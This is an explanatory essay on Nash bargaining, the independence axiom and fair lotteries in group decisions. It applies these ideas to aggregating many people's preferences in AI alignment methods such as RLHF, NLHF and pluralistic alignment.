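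Garrabrant replies that they would refuse the second trade. They chose Atlanta as part of a policy that was fair to both, and Bob got his share in the possible worlds where the offer came. They are "updateless", meaning they keep to the policy they chose before they knew how things would turn out. He adds that they might do this even if they had never discussed a fallback, by asking what they would have agreed to.

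*On The Independence Axiom*, another LessWrong post, explains a 1988 result by Peter Hammond that helps show what we give up by accepting this reply. Hammond showed that the independence axiom follows from two assumptions: that you carry out your plans, and that your choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. Someone who drops the second assumption but still carries out their plans can violate the axiom without being exploited. Edward McClennen defended this approach in 1990 under the name "resolute choice".

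The couple could also protect themselves by foreseeing that they will switch back to Boston and refusing to pay the first penny. But they then lose the plan they like best, and would pay a penny to have someone remove Boston as an option. A resolute couple can keep to that plan without paying to remove Boston.

Johan Gustafsson defends the independence axiom in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book about what exploitation can show about rationality. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree you can still reach, and argues that giving up this assumption to avoid exploitation causes other problems. So both sides can accept Hammond's result while disagreeing about whether California can be a reason to live in Atlanta once it is no longer an option.

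### Three ways to keep the axiom

One commenter proposed including the job offer in the description of the outcomes. "Atlanta after no offer" could then have a different utility from "Atlanta", and the couple could maximize ordinary expected utility.

This can reproduce their choices in a single case, but it misses what they care about. With a 5% chance of an offer, the product is higher with Boston as the fallback, and with an 80% chance it is higher with Atlanta. In both cases the couple is choosing what to do if no offer comes. To reproduce both choices, the outcome would have to include how likely the offer had been, and its utility would have to contain the whole fairness calculation. *Money-Pump Arguments* warns that we can make any sequence of choices look consistent if we can divide outcomes as finely as we like. The book therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be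 rational to care about the difference, so the question is again whether lost chances matter.

Another commenter thought that Bob should compensate Alice, and that they could agree on a kind of insurance: if the offer fails, they move to Boston and Bob more than makes up for her loss. Garrabrant agreed that if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximize the total and arrange compensation afterwards. But he had chosen a big, lifelong decision as his example because compensation might not be possible.

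The numbers support his concession. If Bob could always transfer utility to Alice one for one, either fallback plan would give the couple an expected total of 10.4, which they could split into 5.2 each. They would have no reason to use the choice of city to make things fairer. The conflict with the axiom is therefore most serious for goods that people can't trade or divide.

Garrabrant also asked why anyone would think that Bob can have preferences but the couple can't. In the discussion that followed, Closed Limelike Curves objected to calling the couple's rule a preference. They granted that a group may have good practical reasons to use an inefficient procedure, such as limited information or members with an incentive to lie, but they considered such a procedure a second-best tool of governance. They argued that, by Harsanyi's theorem, only the utilitarian rules give a group anything like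 rational preferences.

For real couples, the dispute is partly about words, since changing the label doesn't change where they should live. The dispute matters more for Garrabrant's wider proposal that individuals should treat their own competing desires as the couple treats Alice's and Bob's preferences, because an individual can't describe the result as just a procedure for governing other people. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because it assumes that the group obeys the independence axiom.

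### Fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond made a better-known case for preferring a lottery in 1967. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, illustrate it with two patients who equally need a hospital's only kidney and have equal rights to it. Most of us would find it less bad if the hospital drew lots than if it simply gave the kidney to one of them, because the patient who died would at least have had a chance.

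The economist Paul Samuelson defended the axiom in 1952 by noting that a coin can't land both ways. He saw no reason why the choice between outcomes for heads should be "contaminated" by the outcomes for tails. The philosopher John Broome likewise asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does.

Bradley and Stefánsson answer that this conflates two ideas. One is that only what actually happens matters, and the other is that the value of what would happen under one condition doesn't depend on what would happen under another. Expected utility theory relies on both, but they think rationality requires neither. They extend Richard Jeffrey's decision theory so that people can value facts about what might have been. Preferring the kidney lottery then maximizes what they call desirability, although no ordinary expected utility function can represent that preference.

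This is a good defense of fair lotteries, but it only partly supports the Nash rule. The two patients have equal claims, while the Nash rule would also require a coin toss between Ann's life and Ben's headache. Also, if the coin has given the kidney to the first patient, handing it over now has a product of 0 and tossing again has a product of 1/4, so a hospital that reapplied the Nash rule would keep tossing forever. It could stop only by sticking to its original plan, whereas someone who values the second patient's having had a chance can stop after one toss.

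### When keeping to the plan is not enough

Gustafsson raises this problem in *Utilitas* as an objection to prioritarianism, a variant of utilitarianism in which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. The "ex-ante" version bases this priority on people's expected well-being, before the outcome is known. When everyone is weighted equally, the Nash rule has the same form, because it adds up the logarithms of people's expected utilities.

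Gustafsson (2022) shows in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* that applying such a rule after each chance event can leave everyone with worse prospects. The following case uses his structure, with numbers chosen to suit the Nash rule. After a coin toss, the group chooses between two options.

| Coin | Equal option (Alice, Bob) | Unequal option (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
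| Heads | 10, 10 | 15, 6 |
| Tails | 10, 10 | 6, 15 |

Whichever way the coin lands, the equal option has the higher product, 100 against 90. But if the group always took the unequal option, Alice and Bob would each expect 10.5 before the toss instead of 10. Letting the group randomize again after the toss only partly solves the problem. The group would then take the unequal option a quarter of the time, giving Alice and Bob an expected 10.125 each.

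A resolute group would choose its plan before the toss, stick to it, and get the 10.5. Gustafsson has two replies. First, once the coin has landed heads, the plan takes 4 from Bob to give 5 to Alice, although Bob ends up worse off than Alice. Everyone now knows this, so it is hard to see how the plan gives priority to the worse off.

The second concerns which moment the group should plan from. If the chance of a job in California had been 5% a month earlier, Alice and Bob would have chosen Boston as their one fallback city then, but they would choose Atlanta if they decided after a promising interview. Either way, they would be following a policy chosen in advance. Planning from the beginning of time would remove this arbitrariness, but some people might never have existed, and it is doubtful that they have any level of well-being in the histories without them. Garrabrant's weights allow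 for uncertain existence, but they don't supply utilities for people in those histories.

So the couple can avoid exploitation, as Garrabrant says. But then where they should live depends on possibilities that are no longer open, and on a starting date that the theory doesn't specify.

### Averaging over people and averaging over outcomes

In *The Geometric Expectation*, Garrabrant describes Nash bargaining as geometrically maximizing expected utility over your uncertainty about who you are, which means averaging over people. He also describes Kelly betting, a strategy for sizing repeated bets, as geometrically maximizing wealth, where the average is over what might happen to one bettor.

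The Nash rule takes the ordinary average over each person's possible outcomes. Suppose Ann is the only person in the group, and she can choose between a utility of 4 for certain and a coin toss between 9 and 1. For a group of one, the Nash rule maximizes expected utility, so she takes the toss, which is worth 5. If she used the geometric average over outcomes instead, the toss would be worth only 3, the square root of 9 × 1, and she would refuse it. Kelly betting doesn't require her to break the independence axiom, since a bettor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth makes the same choices by maximizing expected utility.

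Several objections to geometric averages apply only to averaging over outcomes:

- **Any risk of zero is fatal.** A one-in-a-billion chance of zero utility makes the geometric average zero, however good the other outcomes are. This violates another VNM axiom, continuity. Under the Nash rule, the same risk lowers a person's expected utility by a billionth.
- **It can go against everyone's interests.** Suppose the last 1,000 people alive can take a 51% chance that all survive and a 49% chance that none do, or let a lottery pick 500 survivors. The geometric average of lives saved is 0 for the first option and 500 for the second. But everyone has a better chance of surviving under the first, so the Nash rule selects it.
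- **Irrelevant facts can matter.** Adding the same amount of utility to every outcome can change which gamble has the highest geometric average. Someone might then need to know how many aliens live in distant galaxies before choosing a policy for Earth. Under the Nash rule, a person with the same positive utility under every option multiplies all the products by the same number and doesn't affect the choice.

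If the zero point is what people get without an agreement, anyone the decision doesn't affect has a utility of 0, which makes every product 0. The group therefore has to leave such people out.

The separation also removes an argument for geometric averaging. Some people like it because it rejects a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling everything of value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Under the Nash rule, a single person maximizes expected utility, so the rule doesn't rule out this gamble for them.

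Negative utilities are a problem for both kinds of averaging. A geometric average over outcomes doesn't work if even one outcome is below zero, while the Nash rule still works with bad outcomes as long as each person's expected utility is positive. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains why the Nash rule must be restricted to options that leave nobody below zero. Multiplying two people's expected losses gives a positive number, so without the restriction the rule might select an option that is worse for both.

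## Using the rule for AI that serves many people

Garrabrant's essay doesn't discuss AI. Other people drew the connection, and one of the puzzles they use is older than the essay.

### Merging two AIs

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined one AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips and another whose goal is to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise, so they can't both succeed. They can also both fail, for example if they fight a destructive war or each convert half the universe. One way to cooperate is to hand everything over to a new AI that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities.

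Suppose the new AI would have a 90% chance of success with paperclips and an 88% chance with staples. With equal weights, it would always make paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Other weights only change which AI refuses, except at one exact ratio, where the new AI is indifferent. Both original AIs could accept a merged AI that tosses a coin to choose its goal, and the Nash rule selects this option if each would otherwise get nothing. But an AI that strictly preferred the toss to either goal would violate the independence axiom, as the married couple did, so it couldn't be maximizing a weighted sum.

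One reply is that the AIs could hand over their power, toss a coin that both trust, and build an AI that maximizes only the winner's utility. This works here, and the new AI is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. The fairness lies in the agreement to toss the coin. But a coin toss isn't always the best agreement. If some compromise gave each AI 0.8, a toss between their goals would give each at most 0.5. Maximizing the equally weighted sum would select the compromise, and so would the Nash rule, which selects the coin toss only when there is no good compromise.

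The coin can also be weighted. Suppose a war would give the paperclip AI a 60% chance of success and the staple AI a 20% chance, while a merged AI would be certain to achieve whichever goal it pursued. The Nash rule then gives paperclips a 70% chance and staples a 30% chance, so each AI's chance is ten percentage points higher than in a war.

Dai's second example concerns beliefs. Two AIs find a safe, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% confident that it knows the combination, but their combinations differ. On its own, each AI expects 2.7 from trying, so it would spend the dollar. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35, and leave the safe alone. Both would therefore refuse to merge. The Nash rule can avoid this averaging by calculating each AI's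 expected utility from that AI's own beliefs.

Dai concluded that standard decision theory was made for individuals, but AIs may have to represent groups, either because they have merged or because people designed them to benefit whole societies.

### Geometric utilitarianism

In 2024, the view that groups should follow the weighted Nash rule became known on LessWrong as geometric utilitarianism. Its main mathematical result is that any outcome that gives everyone more than zero and maximizes a weighted sum of utilities also maximizes a weighted geometric mean. If the sum multiplies person i's utility by mᵢ, and that person gets utility uᵢ at the outcome, then their weight in the geometric mean is proportional to mᵢuᵢ. For example, if the attainable utilities are bounded by the quarter circle b² + c² = 1, the outcome (0.6, 0.8) maximizes the sum with multipliers 0.6 and 0.8, and the geometric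 mean with weights 0.36 and 0.64.

The weighted sum and the geometric mean differ when people can trade utility at a constant rate. The weighted sum is then either highest at an extreme division or the same for every division, and a tiny change in the weights can move the best division from one extreme to the other. The geometric mean has a single best division, which shifts gradually as the weights change.

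However, the result means that almost any efficient outcome maximizes the geometric mean for some choice of weights. So knowing that an AI maximizes a weighted geometric mean tells us little unless someone fixed the weights before seeing the outcome.

Supporters of the view take Harsanyi's theorem to show that if a group must satisfy the VNM axioms, its choices can't represent a voluntary agreement among its members. This is right for the paperclip and staple AIs, since no weights suit both, but it is too strong as a general claim. Where a good compromise exists, as in the case that gave each AI 0.8, both could accept a weighted sum that selects it.

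They also hope the approach will help align AI systems with the interests of many people. They divide the task into deciding which options are permissible, choosing the weights, and combining the two into a decision, and they claim to have solved only the last part. They would prefer that nobody build a single powerful system to choose for everyone.

### Factions

With more than two parties, factions make the zero points hard to set. Suppose three parties can share $90 if they all cooperate. Any two can get $80 without the third, and a party on its own gets nothing. If a breakdown means that everyone acts alone, the Nash solution is $30 each. But any two would do better to leave and take $40 each. Setting the zero points at $40 doesn't help, because giving all three parties more than $40 would take more than $120, and they have only $90 to share.

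Grouping people can change the result even when the people stay the same. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can share $120 if they reach a deal, and get $10 each if they don't. If they bargain as individuals, they get $40 each. Now suppose Alice and Bob bargain as a team that scores each outcome by the product of their two amounts. The team's fallback score is 10 × 10 = 100, and maximizing the product of the team's gain and Carol's gain gives Alice and Bob about $37.50 each and Carol about $45. So an AI that combined preferences within each country first, and then across countries, might choose differently from one that combined everybody's at once.

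### When users disagree about the answer

A standard way to tune language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices to give each answer a single score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because each answer gets only one score, the reward model can't represent disagreement between people.

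Suppose 60% of users want answer A and 40% want answer B, and each gets a utility of 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other. The model gives A with probability q. The average utility is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest when q is 1, so a utilitarian always gives A. The logarithm of the weighted geometric mean is

0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q),

which is highest when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), so q is 0.6. The model gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. This lowers the average utility from 0.6 to 0.52, but the minority no longer gets nothing. If B's supporters cared twice as much, the utilitarian would switch to always giving B, while the geometric mean would still give A 60% of the time.

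A method called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) always gives A instead of this result. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The players are two imaginary rivals who each propose an answer and try to win the comparison more often. Since A beats B in 60% of comparisons, each rival always proposes A. Nash bargaining is a different idea, in which the parties are the people whose preferences conflict. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) also uses "Nash" in the equilibrium sense. It draws several answers from a model, compares every pair, and computes an equilibrium over those answers.

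Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, do get 60/40, by a different route. They find each answer's worst result against any rival. If only 40% of people prefer B to A, then at most 40% can have B as their first choice. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to this upper limit. They prove that it satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: moving an answer up people's rankings never makes it less likely.
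- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the method favors it.
- Population-proportional alignment: each answer's probability is at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group with share w can't raise its favorite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences.

Choosing a person at random and giving their favorite answer would also satisfy all four, and would be exactly proportional. But we can't always tell from pairwise comparisons how many people rank each answer first, so no method that uses only these comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, where M is the number of answers.

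Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. They measured proportionality by the movie that did worst relative to its share of first choices, so 1 is perfect and 0 means somebody's favorite never appears. RLHF and NLHF both scored 0, and the new method scored 0.49. However, the new method's choices were less popular. People preferred them to a random movie only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's choice.

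The results for language models are weaker. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, and compared their method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. On questions about favorite colors with simulated users, proportionality rose from 0 to only 0.09. They also used a set of general instructions, with comparisons supplied by GPT-4.1. There, proportionality rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for groups that differed in preferred style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for groups that differed in expertise.

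Kim's method and the geometric mean can disagree when there is a compromise. Suppose we add an answer C that is everyone's second choice and worth 0.7 to everyone. The geometric mean always gives C. Kim's method gives A about 43% of the time, and B and C about 29% each. A's supporters then expect 0.63 and B's expect 0.49, so both groups would be better off with C every time. Kim's method misses this because it uses only the order in which people rank the answers, which would be the same if C were worth only 0.1. A developer therefore has to know how much people like each answer to recognize a compromise.

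### What comparisons reveal

People's choices do contain some information about strength of preference, since they make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far this information goes. In their model each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers x to y with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

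where a higher β means more reliable choices. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average that the method achieves, in the worst case. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many users there are. If people pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34.

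The proof uses a population that splits evenly between any two answers. Suppose 2.3% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The first group chooses A almost every time. The rest choose against it only slightly more than half the time, because they hardly care. A's average utility is 2.34 times that of any other answer, but when there are many answers, no method can find A using only these comparisons.

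NLHF reaches this limit exactly, but RLHF does worse. If training can move the model any distance from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is above 2.34 but no more than 2.34 squared, about 5.5. Developers usually restrict how far the model can move. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which pairs people compare, it has no upper limit. DPO has the same problems. These are worst cases, so they don't show that existing models fall this far short.

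The average in these results puts users on a common scale by assuming that they all have the same β, so that a given gap in utility makes everyone choose equally consistently. Somebody who chooses consistently therefore counts as caring more than somebody who often wavers, though the second person may just be tired or careless. The assumption supplies the scaling factors that Garrabrant couldn't find, but the resulting scale is hard to defend as a measure of what people feel.

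The Nash rule doesn't need a common scale for different people's utilities. With enough comparisons from one person, a developer can work out the gaps between that person's utilities up to a multiplier, which doesn't change which option has the highest product. But the rule also needs each person's zero point, which the comparisons don't reveal.

An assistant can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving different people different answers. If it knows who prefers A and who prefers B, everyone can have a utility of 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) take this approach in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They extend the limit on distortion that NLHF reaches to every group in a list chosen beforehand, even when the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.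 They too assume a common β. The Nash rule is more useful where one choice has to serve everyone, such as a public statement or a default policy.

### Training on the product itself

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, were among the first to propose training on the product of several parties' utilities. Their method records which party made each comparison, learns a separate reward function for each party, and then looks for the single policy that is best under the Nash, utilitarian or egalitarian rule. It uses cautious estimates of the rewards to allow for error. They prove limits on how far the result can fall short of the best policy, given enough suitable data.

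In one example, half the population values A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. When everyone's comparisons are pooled, every pair of options ties, so an ordinary reward model might pick A or C and leave half the people with nothing. The Nash rule picks B, which gives everyone ½. If lotteries are allowed, a coin toss between A and C is just as good under the Nash rule. *Projection Optimization* (2025) develops a more efficient way to train on rules other than the weighted sum.

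Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, train language models with part of the Nash rule. Their aim is to stop personalized models from giving some social groups less accurate answers than others. They maximize the average over groups of

R + λ log R,

where R is a group's reward and λ sets the importance of the logarithm (they also add a tiny constant to R inside the logarithm to avoid zeros). The second term is the Nash rule and the first is utilitarian. Because of the first term, the units matter again: doubling one group's rewards can change which model is best. The rewards also measure accuracy, consistency and fit with an assigned style, so this isn't bargaining over what the groups themselves want. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a method that is further still from bargaining between people, since the parties are training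 objectives.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, also maximize the product without any first term, but they use it to write text rather than to train a model. A language model stands in for each person, and the probability it assigns to a statement counts as that person's utility. The program chooses a lottery over statements that maximizes the product of people's expected utilities.

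Suppose a group containing 40% of the people could leave this lottery and control 40% of the probability. It could not use that share to make one member better off without making another worse off. This follows from the utilitarian half of Garrabrant's theorem, that after rescaling, no lottery gives an average utility above 1. To do better with its share, the group would need a lottery worth at least 2.5 to each member and more to one of them, which would raise the whole population's average above 1.

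In the 60/40 case, the Nash rule gives B's supporters 0.4, which is as much as they could get by leaving. Always choosing A would give them 0, so they would leave. The guarantee doesn't cover the three parties who share $90, because any two of them could leave with more than two thirds of the money.

A lottery is awkward when a group needs one statement to sign, so Blair and Larson switch to the egalitarian rule. They search for the statement that leaves the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible.

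### What a developer would have to settle

A developer first has to decide whose utilities to include. The people who compare answers, the people who use the model and the people its answers affect may be three different groups. Zhong and colleagues take as given who the parties are, how much weight each one gets and which preferences are allowed to count.

The choice of weights alone can then change the result. In the 60/40 case, weighting each person equally gives A 60% of the time, while weighting the two groups equally gives it 50%. Nguyen and colleagues weight social groups equally, which gives each member of a small group more influence than each member of a large one.

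The zero point is easier to overlook. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that designers have to specify what each party gets if cooperation fails, but usually leave this implicit. Suppose the fallback in the 60/40 case is that the model refuses to answer. A's supporters rate a refusal the same as B, but B's supporters rate it halfway between A and B. B's supporters now consider A worse than the fallback, and the Nash rule chooses A only 30% of the time instead of 60%.

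B's supporters would therefore gain by pretending to find A worse than a refusal, though exaggerating all their feelings equally wouldn't help them. Zhong and colleagues assume that people don't give feedback strategically, and they acknowledge later work showing that methods like theirs can reward misreporting.

A developer could measure the zero point by including the fallback among the answers that people compare. Each person, or each group of people with similar preferences, would also have to make enough comparisons to show how far above the fallback they place the other answers. One anonymous comparison per user, as in the model of Gölz and colleagues, would not be enough.
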